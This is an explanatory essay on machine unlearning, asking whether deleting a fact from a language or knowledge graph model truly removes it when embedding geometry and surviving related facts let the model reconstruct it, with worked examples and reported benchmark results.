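# Can unlearning remove a fact that embedding geometry lets the model reconstruct?

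## What it means to remove a fact from a model

Machine unlearning is the attempt to delete particular training data, or what a model learned from it, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. Most of the early work responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand that companies erase their personal data, but deleting the original data does not change a model already trained on it. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so researchers try to edit the existing model. Developers now also use these methods to remove copyrighted text and dangerous knowledge.

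A good deal of what people want gone is factual, and facts rarely stand alone. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented family. A language model has learned that Wyatt Ross is the child of Camila Flores. Someone edits the model until it stops giving that answer. But ask it for Camila's husband and it still answers Xavier Ross; ask for Wyatt's father and it answers Xavier Ross again. Anyone who reads those two answers side by side will conclude that Camila is Wyatt's mother. (In a real family this would only be likely, since Xavier might have had Wyatt with somebody else. In the invented one, a rule makes it certain.)

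Did the edit remove the fact? That depends on what one wants from a removal, and researchers have wanted at least four different things.

### Triples, embeddings and the retrained reference

A fact of this kind can be written as a triple (subject, relation, object), and a knowledge graph is a large collection of triples. The target fact is the one to delete, (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). The two triples about Xavier are supporting facts, because someone can infer the target from them.

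An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a model learns for an entity, a relation or a word. It can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. A knowledge graph model has one embedding for each entity and each relation, and it scores a triple from its three embeddings. Every fact about Camila therefore draws on the same vector for Camila. A language model also starts from embeddings, of words and word fragments, but it passes them through many further layers of weights, and it is much harder to tell where in the model a given fact is stored.

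Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set and a retained set. The forget set contains what the model should forget, here every training example stating that Wyatt is Camila's child. The retained set contains everything else, including the facts about Xavier. The usual standard of comparison is the retrained reference (also called the oracle or the gold model), a model trained from scratch on the retained set alone. Hardly anyone can afford to build one for a large commercial model, which is partly why so much of the evidence comes from small models and made-up people.

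### How gradient methods delete a fact

In ordinary training, an algorithm changes a model's weights in small steps, each of which makes the training text a little more probable under the model. Gradient ascent reverses these steps on the forget set. If p is the probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer, training minimises the average of −log p, while gradient ascent minimises the average of log p, so p falls. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) brought the method to language models. It reported that a few updates stopped a model reproducing chosen passages, with little damage to the larger models tested, though forgetting many passages at once did real harm. The method has no built-in stopping point. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed for a simple classifier that gradient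 ascent pushes on an example about as strongly after the model has forgotten it as before. In the paper's language model experiments, gradient ascent soon made general performance collapse and turned the outputs to gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimisation as the remedy. It shrinks the gradient ascent steps as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. The method is adapted from one that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it uses only the rejected ones. Let p₀ be the probability that the model gave to the unwanted answer before unlearning, and p its current probability. The method minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where β is a positive number set by the developer. Each example's gradient ascent step is therefore multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β). At the start p equals p₀, so the weight is 1 and the two methods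 take the same step. With β = 1, the weight is about 0.02 by the time p has dropped to a hundredth of p₀, and the example barely changes the model. As β approaches zero, the method becomes gradient ascent. In a logistic regression setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under their method.

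Neither loss covers the facts that should stay, which depend on the same weights. So developers usually add a second term, the ordinary training loss on the retained set, and minimise the sum. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark that Maini and colleagues built around fictitious authors, showed that methods with such a term outperformed those that used the forget set alone. Zhang and colleagues were surprised to find that the term also helped with forgetting. As they raised its weight from 0 to 2, the model's behaviour on the deleted questions moved closer to that of the retrained reference, but it moved away again at higher weights. They conjecture that the term preserves the form of an answer while the forgetting term spoils the content. But if the retained set includes the facts about Xavier, the procedure that deletes the target fact about Camila also protects the facts that reveal it.

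### Four senses of "removed"

The easiest requirement to meet is suppression, which means that the model stops giving the fact when asked. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question about Wyatt's mother has suppressed the fact, whether or not its weights still hold it. Jang and colleagues defined forgetting in roughly this way. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model predicts and continues it no better than it does the average passage from outside its training data. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang and Lee (2026) object that such tests measure only outputs, which can't show whether information has left a network or only stopped appearing in its outputs. They located internal features of a supposedly forgotten class, steered the network along them at run time, and used what the network recovered to distinguish deletion from suppression.

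Another definition requires the model to behave like the retrained reference. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for this alone. They class gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation as suppression because neither guarantees such a match. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) explain in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that the reference may still get a deleted example right by generalising from the rest of its data, in which case a model that matches it perfectly will too. Unlearning in this sense removes only the extra knowledge that came from training on the forget set.

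The memorisation score, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Vitaly Feldman, is the probability that a model trained with an example gets it right, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Suppose the first probability is 0.99 for the fact that Camila is Wyatt's mother. If models retrained without that fact name her only 2% of the time, the score is 0.97, and unlearning has to remove nearly all of the model's ability to answer correctly. If they name her 90% of the time, the score is 0.09, and an editor who wants to match the retrained reference should leave the model almost unchanged. The edited model would still name Camila, so it would fail a test of suppression. A model that answers "I don't know" would pass that test but fail to match the reference, which would have given a name.

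Gradient ascent is a poor tool in the second situation because it lowers p regardless of what p is in the reference. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) studied forget sets that are statistically dependent on the retained data. In a logistic regression example, they found that combining ascent on the forget set with descent on the retained data left the model further from the reference than the original model had been. In their experiments with image classifiers, most runs either barely changed the model or ruined it.

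The reference itself also poses a difficulty, because developers train language models in stages and the order of the stages affects the resulting model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two linear models have learned the same datasets in opposite orders, the same gradient ascent drives their predictions apart exponentially fast. After enough steps, at most one of them can be close to the reference. Llama and Qwen language models also diverged within a few updates. The result covers only methods that use the forget set's gradients alone, so it may not apply to methods that add a loss on retained data.

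Wu and colleagues require instead that nobody be able to infer the fact from what the model still holds. They call a deletion deep if it meets this test and superficial if it doesn't, and they define the test by logical rules such as the one about husbands and fathers. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, consider such rules too rigid. One can suspect, without proof, that a person who oversees a company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions is its chief executive. They therefore use a human or machine judge to score how strongly the remaining facts support the target, and they count the target as unlearned if the score is below a chosen threshold.

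To meet this demand in Camila's case, the developer must delete more facts, such as the fact that Xavier is her husband. But the retrained reference still has that fact, because it was in the retained set. Whenever the reference has learned retained facts that imply the target, no model can both match the reference and block the inference, so the developer has to choose between this demand and the previous one.

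The last requirement concerns further training. Models continue to be trained after release, and a deleted fact can return even when the new data does not contain it. The unlearned model is again compared with the reference. For language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) starts from the expectation that harmless further training will not bring the target back in a retrained model but tends to in an unlearned one. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026) explain in *When Forgotten Facts Return* that knowledge graphs need a more careful comparison, because facts in a graph predict one another and the reference therefore recovers some of the deleted ones by itself. They give both models identical further training and count as leakage only the recovery in the unlearned model beyond that in the reference.

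Their subtraction separates re-inference from residue, which can look alike from outside the model. In re-inference, the model recovers the target from supporting facts, as the reference can. Residue is a trace of the original training that survived in the weights and that the reference never had. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean, and a reference on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference's outputs until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they went on to train both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it far faster than the reference did. A randomly initialised model that had learned to copy the same outputs had no such head start. The experiment shows that residue can remain even when a model's outputs closely match the reference's, but because Korean is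 a whole language, it gives little indication of how large the residue of a single triple would be.

### The argument in premises

In Wu and colleagues' account of Camila's case, a person does the reasoning by combining two of the model's answers. It would be more troubling if the model could recover the deleted fact without that person, because the way it stores the surviving facts already contains the deleted one.

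1. Related facts jointly fix where entities lie in the embedding space.
2. Deleting one fact leaves the others in place.
3. What remains determines the deleted fact closely.

So a model that keeps the neighbouring facts can still produce the deleted one.

Each premise may hold for some facts and fail for others. Whether related facts fix positions depends on how the model stores what it learns. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to memorise the links of a graph and found that the embeddings reflected distances across the whole graph, even between points that had never appeared together. They suggest that this interdependence may limit unlearning. However, their evidence that models can reason with this arrangement comes from symbolic tasks. A model could also, in principle, store each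 association separately, and then Camila's position would reveal nothing about Wyatt.

The retained loss is meant to keep the other facts in place, but it does not guarantee this. In a knowledge graph model, the deleted fact and the surviving ones share Camila's vector, and moving it far enough to spoil the deleted fact's score disturbs the other scores too. A clumsy deletion might well destroy the supporting facts by accident, leaving the model unable to use them to reconstruct the deleted fact.

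Target facts differ most in how closely the remaining facts determine them. In the invented family, the two facts about Xavier determine who Wyatt's mother is. Birth years in the same dataset are only partly determined. Wu and colleagues drew each child's birth year from a range that depends on the mother's, so knowing hers narrows the possibilities for the child's. If the training data had contained Camila's telephone number, facts about her relatives would not help to reconstruct it.

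Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not necessarily follow, because an arrangement of points can determine a fact without the model ever extracting it. This is less of a problem for a knowledge graph model, which computes its scores directly from the embeddings. A language model's other layers lie between its embeddings and its answer, and they would have to use the arrangement when someone asks who Wyatt's mother is.

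## Lookup and geometry as two ways to store facts

The first premise, that related facts fix where entities lie in the embedding space, fails for a model that stores each link between entities as a separate entry. Removing one entry deletes that link and nothing else. But a model can memorise the same links just as perfectly by arranging the entities so that their positions reproduce the links, in which case there is no single entry to remove.

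### Two formulas for the same links

We can represent the facts as a graph, with a node for each entity and an edge between any two entities that occur together in the training data. This graph leaves out how the entities are related. Knowledge graph models include the relation, often as a shift from one entity's position to another's. A network that has memorised the graph takes a node u as input and gives every node v a score, which should be high if an edge joins u and v.

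Noroozizadeh and colleagues define lookup memory, which they call associative, by the score

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) is the embedding of u and W is a matrix of weights in a later layer. The embeddings are arbitrary vectors nearly at right angles to one another, so they serve only as labels. The edges are in W, which is a sum with one term, the matrix Φ(x)Φ(y)ᵀ, for each edge (x, y). If all embeddings have length one and stand exactly at right angles, the term for (x, y) adds 1 to the score when x is u and y is v, and adds 0 otherwise. A stored edge therefore scores 1 and every other pair scores 0. To delete an edge, one subtracts its term from W.

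*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) shows that a fact can be removed cleanly from a model that actually has such a store. The model keeps facts from its input text as a sum of terms in one memory vector. With five facts in the text, it answered 82.5% of questions correctly. After the researchers subtracted the terms for one fact, accuracy on that fact fell to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the other four was 84.1%. But this store holds what the model has just read, so the researchers could recompute the terms from the text. An editor has no such list of terms for facts learned in training.

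Geometric memory, in its simplest form, has no W. The score is

Φ(u) · Φ(v)

so the embeddings themselves have to carry the graph, and nodes that share an edge need vectors pointing in similar directions. Let A be the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair with an edge and a 0 for each pair without. The embeddings then factorise A: the table of all their dot products approximately gives A back. Two nodes that never occurred together also get a score, and it depends on where the other facts have put them. And Φ(u) enters the score of u with every other node, just as Camila's vector enters the score of every fact about her. Fazel and colleagues trace the return of deleted facts in knowledge graph models to the entities that those facts share with the new training data.

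Both descriptions are simplified, and a real network may combine the two kinds of storage. Noroozizadeh and colleagues say it is unclear how to separate them in a network with many layers. They also grant that lookup is enough to explain how Transformers (the architecture behind most language models) handle unrelated facts, but geometry matters once facts depend on one another.

### Why a few directions carry distant relations

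The surprising part of the geometric account is that a model trained only on neighbouring pairs should end up with information about distant ones. The reason lies in the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix. If edges run both ways, one can write the matrix as a sum

A = λ₁e₁e₁ᵀ + λ₂e₂e₂ᵀ + …

where each eigenvector e assigns one number to every node, and its eigenvalue λ gives its weight in the sum. Now multiply A by itself ℓ times. The entry for u and v in the result counts the routes of ℓ steps from u to v, including routes that double back. The eigenvectors stay the same, but each eigenvalue is now λ to the power ℓ. If λ₁ is twice λ₂, it counts 32 times as much after five steps. Long routes therefore depend almost entirely on the leading eigenvectors. A model that keeps only those has lost some detail about who is directly joined to whom, but it has kept most of the information about which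 nodes many long routes connect.

One of the small graphs in the paper is a ring of 15 nodes. One eigenvector gives every node the same number, so it can't tell them apart. The next two are a cosine and a sine, which together place the nodes evenly around a circle. Two nodes k steps apart then have a dot product proportional to the cosine of 24k degrees, which is 0.91 for neighbours, 0.67 at two steps, 0.31 at three, and −0.98 at seven steps, the farthest apart two nodes can be. Yet each training example contained only two neighbouring nodes. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that a simple two-layer network trained on such examples ended up using two dimensions for the ring, although it had 100 available. In a small Transformer, the similarity between embeddings also fell gradually around the ring.

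### Finding a path the model never saw

Their main experiment uses a graph that Bachmann and Nagarajan designed to defeat models trained to predict the next word or symbol. In this path-star graph, many paths of equal length run outwards from one root. Noroozizadeh and Nagarajan's team built graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and 10,000 paths. Some training examples each gave a single edge, and together these covered every edge in both directions. The others gave the node at the far end of a path, and the model had to write out the route to it from the root. These route examples covered 75% of the paths. The researchers tested the model on the remaining paths, for which the training data had included every edge but not the full route.

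The first step out of the root is the hard part. The model has to choose among up to 10,000 branches there, where a guess is right 0.01% of the time, while each later node has only one onward neighbour. With a lookup store, the model would have to trace the path backwards from its end, looking up each previous node in turn without writing anything down. The researchers argue that this should be very hard to learn, because the model's answers are no better than guesses until it has the entire chain of lookups right, so training can't favour better partial solutions over worse ones. They expect the time needed to learn the task to grow exponentially with the length of the path, an intuition they support with related results but do not prove for their task.

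They also trained models on the first step alone to rule out other help. A Transformer still predicted the first step on unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, and so did Mamba, a sequence model without attention. Success depended on memorising both directions of each edge, since models that had seen only the outward direction struggled.

Two comparisons suggest that the models relied on the geometry of their embeddings to solve the task. When the researchers put a fresh graph in the prompt, so that the model had to read it instead of remembering it, performance stayed at chance on graphs with 20 paths or fewer. When they froze a Transformer's embeddings, so that no geometry could form in them, it failed to learn the task from memory even after 50,000 passes through the data. In the successful models, the embeddings of a path's end and its first node were closer together than those of nodes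 from different paths. The model could therefore replace a chain of lookups with a single comparison, by picking the neighbour of the root nearest to the given end.

So a sequence model can output a relation that appears in no training example, using embedding positions learned from other examples. It could reconstruct a deleted fact the same way.

### Why a model would end up with a geometry

The geometry also appeared in models that Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained only on single edges, so practice in finding routes did not produce it. When they later trained one of these models to find routes, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths before its performance deteriorated.

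The models also had room for a lookup table. When their embeddings were frozen, the same small networks stored the same small graphs by lookup. Geometry arose even in a network that had 512 dimensions for a handful of nodes and was trained without weight decay or dropout, two standard methods of discouraging a network from merely memorising.

Lookup is also the easier solution to find. On the small graphs, a wide network with frozen embeddings stored all the edges in two training steps. The same network with trainable embeddings took about 100 steps to form a geometry, and about 200 in a further set of runs. The gap is large, but the comparison isn't quite like for like, because the lookup runs used a higher learning rate, which was too high for the geometry to form.

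A preference for compact descriptions does not seem to explain why training would favour geometry over lookup in a ring. A ring has as many edges as nodes, so listing its n edges takes about n log n bits. The researchers estimate that recording the nodes' positions takes about 2n log(n/2) bits, which is more for all but the smallest rings.

The researchers instead propose a spectral bias, a tendency of gradient training to favour the leading eigenvectors. They studied it in the two-layer network, which has only embeddings and so cannot store an ordinary lookup table. During training, the embeddings' components along the minor eigenvectors shrank. The size of each update depends on a second matrix, which came to cancel any component along the leading eigenvectors. Once the embeddings were confined to those directions, the updates shrank to almost nothing and the network settled. The support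 for this account is mostly empirical, with a partial proof. The researchers leave open why a deeper network, which could use lookup, also develops a geometry, and they conjecture that Transformers combine a geometry with some lookup.

The outcome also depends on the initial embeddings and the training settings. One run on the ring started with embeddings drawn from a much wider spread than usual and used a low learning rate. The network then stored the ring by lookup, with embeddings almost at right angles to each other. Raising any one of the learning rate, weight decay or dropout made the result more geometric again. In principle, a developer who expected deletion requests could try to train a model towards lookup, though the model might lose the ability to connect facts, which is what makes geometry useful.

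Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) found no geometry in some of the same graphs. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, they trained small Transformers to name a successor of each node in 60-node graphs, with at least 99.9% accuracy. They then measured the rank correlation between distances in the graph and distances between the model's internal vectors, where 1 means that both put all pairs of nodes in the same order. The correlation was about 0.04 for chains and rings, 0.33 for irregularly wired graphs in which every node has three neighbours, and 0.63 for small-world graphs, which combine local clusters with a few long shortcuts. Their explanation is that nodes in a chain or ring are interchangeable for the task, so many arrangements fit the data equally well, and few of those resemble the graph.

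Part of the disagreement about rings may come from the measurement. Reddy and colleagues used one-way edges for rings in their main runs, so the node just behind another is 59 steps away along the arrows. Over all ordered pairs, the correlation between embedding distance and graph distance would be zero even for a perfect circle. But they report the same pattern with two-way edges, and a perfectly straight line of embeddings would have scored 1 on a one-way chain, so edge direction can't fully explain the disagreement. The embeddings may also form a zigzag, as in some of Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks, where neighbours landed far apart and nodes two steps apart landed close together. These positions still encode the graph, but a comparison of plain distances would miss it, and Reddy and colleagues accept that their measures could overlook some kinds of organisation. The small-world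 result is probably more relevant to deletion, because networks of relatives or colleagues look more like small-world graphs than like rings.

### A deleted link that the others restore

A small calculation shows how geometry can let a model reconstruct a deleted fact. If five people all know one another, a five-by-five matrix of ones can represent this, counting each person as knowing themselves for simplicity. A geometric store needs only one number per person to reproduce this matrix. If each person's number is 1, the product for every pair is 1.

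Now delete the link between two of them, Ana and Ben, and rebuild the store from what is left, still with one number per person. The closest fit in the least-squares sense (the best rank-one approximation) uses the leading eigenvector of the new matrix. By symmetry, Ana and Ben share one value, a, and the other three share another, b. The values have to satisfy

a + 3b = λa and 2a + 3b = λb

which gives λ = 2 + √7, or about 4.65. After scaling, Ana and Ben each have the number 0.85 and the others 1.03. The product for Ana and Ben is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, although the matrix now has a 0 for them. In a group of twenty, the same calculation gives 0.91.

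| Pair | Lookup | Geometry, five people | Geometry, twenty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben (deleted) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Ana or Ben with anyone else | 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Any two of the others | 1 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The rebuilt store serves as the retrained reference because it never contained the deleted link. Its score of 0.72 for Ana and Ben therefore comes entirely from re-inference, not from any residue of that link. The store would give them the same score if they had never met. Someone who sees the score learns that the two fit the pattern of their group, which is good evidence of a friendship in some groups and poor evidence in others.

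The result depends on how much the store compresses. With a second number per person, the score for Ana and Ben falls to 0.22. In this example, a plain dot product can't bring it any lower, however many numbers each person has, because the remaining correction has a negative eigenvalue. A model with further weights can apply the correction and bring the score to 0, but anyone who can read the embeddings could still discard the minor directions and recover the 0.72. Noroozizadeh and colleagues count such complete factorisations as geometric for the similar reason that a suitable probe can still extract the distant relations from them.

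If a sixth person, Femi, knows only Ana, deleting that link leaves Femi unconnected to the group. The leading eigenvector then gives Femi the number 0, so Femi's score with everyone, including Ana, is 0. Even before the deletion, the store with one number per person gave the link between Femi and Ana a score of only 0.27. The compression that restores a deleted link among close friends is bad at recording an isolated one. To recall an isolated link, a model needs another dimension or a lookup entry.

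The edges of the path-star graph are more like Femi's link than like Ana and Ben's. As the researchers point out, nobody can infer a given edge from the others. If a developer deleted one edge from each of a hundred paths, the remaining edges would not show which broken ends had been connected. So the task that gives the best evidence of a geometry contains hardly any edges that the geometry could restore. In that task, the model infers a relation between the two ends of an intact path.

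(None of these figures would carry over to a trained network, which minimises a different loss and, in the two-layer case, relies on the eigenvectors of a slightly different matrix. But the contrast between Ana's case and Femi's doesn't depend on such details.)

### What an edit does to a geometry

The calculation covers a store rebuilt from scratch after the deletion, but in practice developers change an existing model. The closest evidence on how this affects a geometry comes from knowledge editing, which replaces one fact with another. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) arranged 2,048 invented entities in three separate rings, each in its own random order. They then trained a two-layer Transformer on facts that named an entity's neighbours up to four steps away, clockwise or anticlockwise. After training, the model's internal representations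 also formed rings.

In one test relevant to deletion, run before any editing, the researchers withheld the reverse of some facts from the training text. For instance, the text might state that entity 12 comes clockwise after entity 7, but not that 7 comes anticlockwise after 12. The model answered questions about the withheld facts correctly 94% to 99% of the time, depending on the ring, about as often as it recalled facts in the text. A withheld fact is in the same position as a target fact in a retrained reference that has kept a supporting fact, so in this setup the reference would produce the target almost every time.

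They then edited the model with ROME (rank-one model editing), which treats one layer as a lookup table and makes a small change to its weights, meant to alter the entry for a single fact. Each edit replaced a correct neighbour with a wrong one. When the wrong answer lay one step from the right one on the ring, accuracy on facts about that ring fell by 1.5 percentage points. At two steps it fell by 67 points, and at four steps by 78. Accuracy fell about as much on facts about the other two rings, which the edit was not supposed to affect. The distances between representations also changed, about fifteen times as much at four steps as at one. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. Even edits that corrected one of the model's mistakes lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average, and accuracy fell most in the models whose geometry had changed most.

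The researchers consider this compelling evidence, though not formal proof, that the distortion causes the loss. They saw a milder version in Llama 3, an eight-billion-parameter language model. After they taught it a false order of the months, the ring that the months formed inside the model lost its shape, and the model's score on a general reasoning test declined gradually as the false answers moved further from the true ones.

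The one-step edits left nearly all the neighbouring facts in place, so a model could still have used them to work out the old answer. The larger edits destroyed most of the facts needed to do so, along with much else that the developer wanted to keep. But the published averages don't show how often an edited model could recover the overwritten fact. Editing also differs from unlearning because it inserts a specific new answer, and the retain loss in many unlearning methods might preserve the surrounding structure better than ROME did.

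*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that edited language models still encode the original facts, because the edits mainly redirect the model's attention and so keep those facts out of its answers. A sparse mask over the weights, trained on a few edits, restored the original answers for other edits. This residue could survive in a lookup store as easily as in a geometric one.

### Deleting links from a graph network

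Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that a geometry may limit unlearning, but they did not test this. They worked with small and medium-sized models trained from scratch, and they call the extension to natural language highly non-trivial. Nobody appears to have deleted an edge from one of these sequence models and checked whether the geometry restores it.

The nearest test concerns graph neural networks, which take a graph as input and compute a vector for each node by repeatedly combining its vector with those of its neighbours. *Lethe* (D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that deleted 5% of the links from several large graphs, then tested whether an attacker with the model and the remaining graph could tell deleted links from pairs of nodes that were never linked. The score is the probability that the attack ranks a random deleted link above a random unlinked pair,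 so 0.5 means guessing. On a network of citations between 169,000 papers, one attack scored 0.833 against both the original model and a model retrained without the deleted links. On the other four graphs, retraining lowered the score by at most 0.004, and on two of them the score rose.

If the attack recovers the deleted links as easily from the retrained model as from the original, it must be relying on re-inference. D'Angelo and colleagues treat 0.5 as the ideal for any unlearning method, whatever the retrained model scores. If the goal were to match the retrained model, 0.833 would be a perfect score. It is harder to determine how much of the inference comes from the model's geometry, because the attacker already has the remaining links. The networks also use information about each node, such as the words in a paper, and two papers on the same narrow subject are likely to cite each other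 regardless of any model.

Another attack in the same benchmark tests how strongly one node influences the model's output for another. On four of the five graphs, it scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 for deleted links with few alternative routes around them, whichever unlearning method the researchers used. Contrary to what the example of Ana and Ben suggests, scores were lower, between 0.38 and 0.64, for links in well-connected regions like theirs. The researchers explain that in a dense region each link contributes only a small part of what reaches a node, so its own effect is hard to pick out. A dense neighbourhood can therefore make a link easier to guess from the other links while making its own trace in the model harder to find.

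## How a knowledge graph model predicts a deleted fact

Large knowledge graphs are missing many facts, and people build models to predict them. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, cite an estimate that more than 66% of the people in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public graphs, have no recorded birthplace. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, and link prediction is the task of finding missing triples. Given a subject and a relation, such as Ana and nationality, the model scores every entity in the graph as a possible object and ranks them. It can also rank possible subjects for a given relation and object.

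A reference model retrained without the deleted triple ranks candidates for it in the same way as for a triple that nobody ever recorded, because both are missing from its training data. The better the model predicts missing triples, the less a deletion achieves.

### Relations as shifts and rotations

The simplest widely used model that represents relations as shifts is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*. If h, r and t are the embeddings of the subject (or head), the relation and the object (or tail), then h + r should land near t whenever the triple is true. The score is the distance

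d = ‖h + r − t‖

and a smaller distance means a more plausible triple. In training, the algorithm takes a true triple, swaps its head or its tail for a random entity, and compares the two distances. The loss is max(0, γ + d(true) − d(swapped)), so the vectors keep moving until the true triple is closer than the swapped one by at least the margin γ. A missing fact counts as false only in the rare case that a random swap happens to produce it.

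RotatE, a later model, uses rotations instead of shifts. Each coordinate of an entity is a complex number, or a point in a plane, and each relation rotates that point by a fixed angle. The score is again a distance, now between the rotated head and the tail. Rotations can represent some relations that shifts can't. Marriage holds in both directions, so in TransE its shift would have to be zero, which would put both spouses at the same point. RotatE can represent marriage as a half turn, which leads back to the start when applied twice, so spouses can have different positions. A third model, TransH, keeps the shifts but first projects both entities onto a plane specific to the relation, so people who share a birthplace don't have to share a position.

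Researchers usually summarise the rankings as a mean reciprocal rank. Suppose a model answers three queries about Ana, ranking the right nationality first, the right birthplace fourth and the right employer twentieth. The reciprocal ranks are 1, 1/4 and 1/20, and their mean is 0.43. The mean depends mostly on right answers ranked near the top. Moving the employer from twentieth to tenth would add less than 0.02, while moving the birthplace from fourth to first would add 0.25. Many queries have several right answers. A query asking who was born in Porto, for example, has thousands. Bordes and colleagues therefore proposed removing the other known answers from the list before counting the rank, and most later work does the same.

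### Ana's nationality

Two dimensions are enough to show how TransE recovers a deleted fact. (This Ana has nothing to do with the friendship network above.) Suppose that training has produced these vectors:

| Entity or relation | Vector |
|---|---|
| Ana | (0, 0) |
| Porto | (1, 2) |
| Portugal | (3, 1) |
| born in | (1, 2) |
| located in | (2, −1) |
| nationality | (3, 1) |

Ana plus "born in" is (1, 2), which is Porto. Porto plus "located in" is (3, 1), which is Portugal. Ana plus "nationality" is also (3, 1), so all three triples have a distance of zero, the best possible score.

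If we delete the triple (Ana, nationality, Portugal) and train a new model, the birthplace triple still fits exactly with Ana at (0, 0), and the triple for Porto's location still fixes Portugal's position. The model learns the nationality vector from other people's triples. Most of these people are citizens of the country where they were born, so the vector that fits them is the sum of the birthplace and location vectors, (1, 2) + (2, −1) = (3, 1). If training settles on the same solution, the deleted triple still has a distance of zero, even though it wasn't in the new model's training data.

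An inequality shows how hard it is for an editor to prevent this. Write b, l and n for the vectors of "born in", "located in" and "nationality". For any positions at all,

Ana + n − Portugal = (Ana + b − Porto) + (Porto + l − Portugal) + (n − b − l)

and so the distance of the deleted triple can't exceed the sum of three lengths: the distance of the birthplace triple, the distance of the location triple, and the mismatch between n and b + l. If each is 0.1, the deleted triple has a distance of at most 0.3. To push it further away, an editor must damage one of the supporting facts or change what "nationality" means for everybody. RotatE has a similar bound, because rotating two points together doesn't change the distance between them. (A small distance doesn't guarantee first place, though, since another country might be closer still.)

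The same arithmetic produces false answers. Luca was also born in Porto, to Italian parents, and is Italian. If the birthplace is the only fact about Luca in the training data, Luca's vector is also (0, 0), and the model ranks Portugal first with the same perfect score as for Ana. Someone who looks only at the model can't tell which of the two is Portuguese.

Suppose that the training data includes Luca's nationality, and that Italy is at (4, 4). The birthplace fits exactly if Luca is at (0, 0), while the nationality fits exactly if Luca is at (1, 3), because (1, 3) + (3, 1) = (4, 4). If training minimises squared distances and the other vectors stay fixed, Luca ends up halfway between these points, at (0.5, 1.5), and Italy and Portugal tie as the predicted nationality. Deleting the nationality moves Luca back to (0, 0), and the model then ranks Portugal, the wrong answer, above Italy.

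But this works only because the graph contains so little about Luca. Suppose it also contained three more facts, perhaps a language, a school and a football club, that each fit exactly when Luca is at (1, 3). After the nationality is deleted, Luca's best position would be the average of one point at (0, 0) and three at (1, 3), which is (0.75, 2.25). Adding the nationality vector gives (3.75, 3.25), which is 0.79 from Italy and 2.37 from Portugal, so the model would recover the exception as well.

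There is a general formula behind these cases. An entity with k facts has its best position at the average, m, of the k points at which each fact would fit exactly. Deleting a fact that fits at p moves the entity by

(m − p) / (k − 1)

If the other facts point to the same place as the deleted one, m − p is close to zero and the entity's vector barely moves. It also moves very little if the entity has many facts, because k − 1 is large. Deletion moves the vector far only when the entity has few other facts and they point somewhere different from the deleted one. The formula is only a guide, because real training uses other losses, keeps entity vectors at a fixed length in TransE, and moves all the vectors at once.

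### How retrained models rank deleted facts

Testing a model retrained without the deleted triples shows whether this happens in real graphs. Fazel and colleagues did this as a by-product of their study of relearning and report the results in an appendix. They used FB15k-237, a set of Freebase facts about 14,541 entities with 237 relations, and CoDEx-L, a larger set from Wikidata. They randomly selected 10% of each set's training triples as the forget set, or 27,211 triples in FB15k-237. The original and retrained models had the same architecture, settings and random seed. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks. Test facts are true triples that neither model trained on.

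| Graph and model | Original, deleted facts | Retrained, deleted facts | Retrained, test facts | Retrained, retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.273 | 0.221 | 0.214 | 0.293 |
| FB15k-237, TransH | 0.255 | 0.210 | 0.205 | 0.274 |
| FB15k-237, RotatE | 0.308 | 0.213 | 0.220 | 0.330 |
| CoDEx-L, TransE | 0.235 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.266 |
| CoDEx-L, TransH | 0.241 | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.270 |
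| CoDEx-L, RotatE | 0.278 | 0.155 | 0.157 | 0.324 |

On FB15k-237, the retrained TransE kept 81% of the original model's score on the deleted facts, which it had never seen, and the retrained RotatE kept 69%. On CoDEx-L, they kept 63% and 56%. In every row, the retrained model scored the deleted facts about as well as ordinary test facts, because deleting a triple had turned it into a held-out triple.

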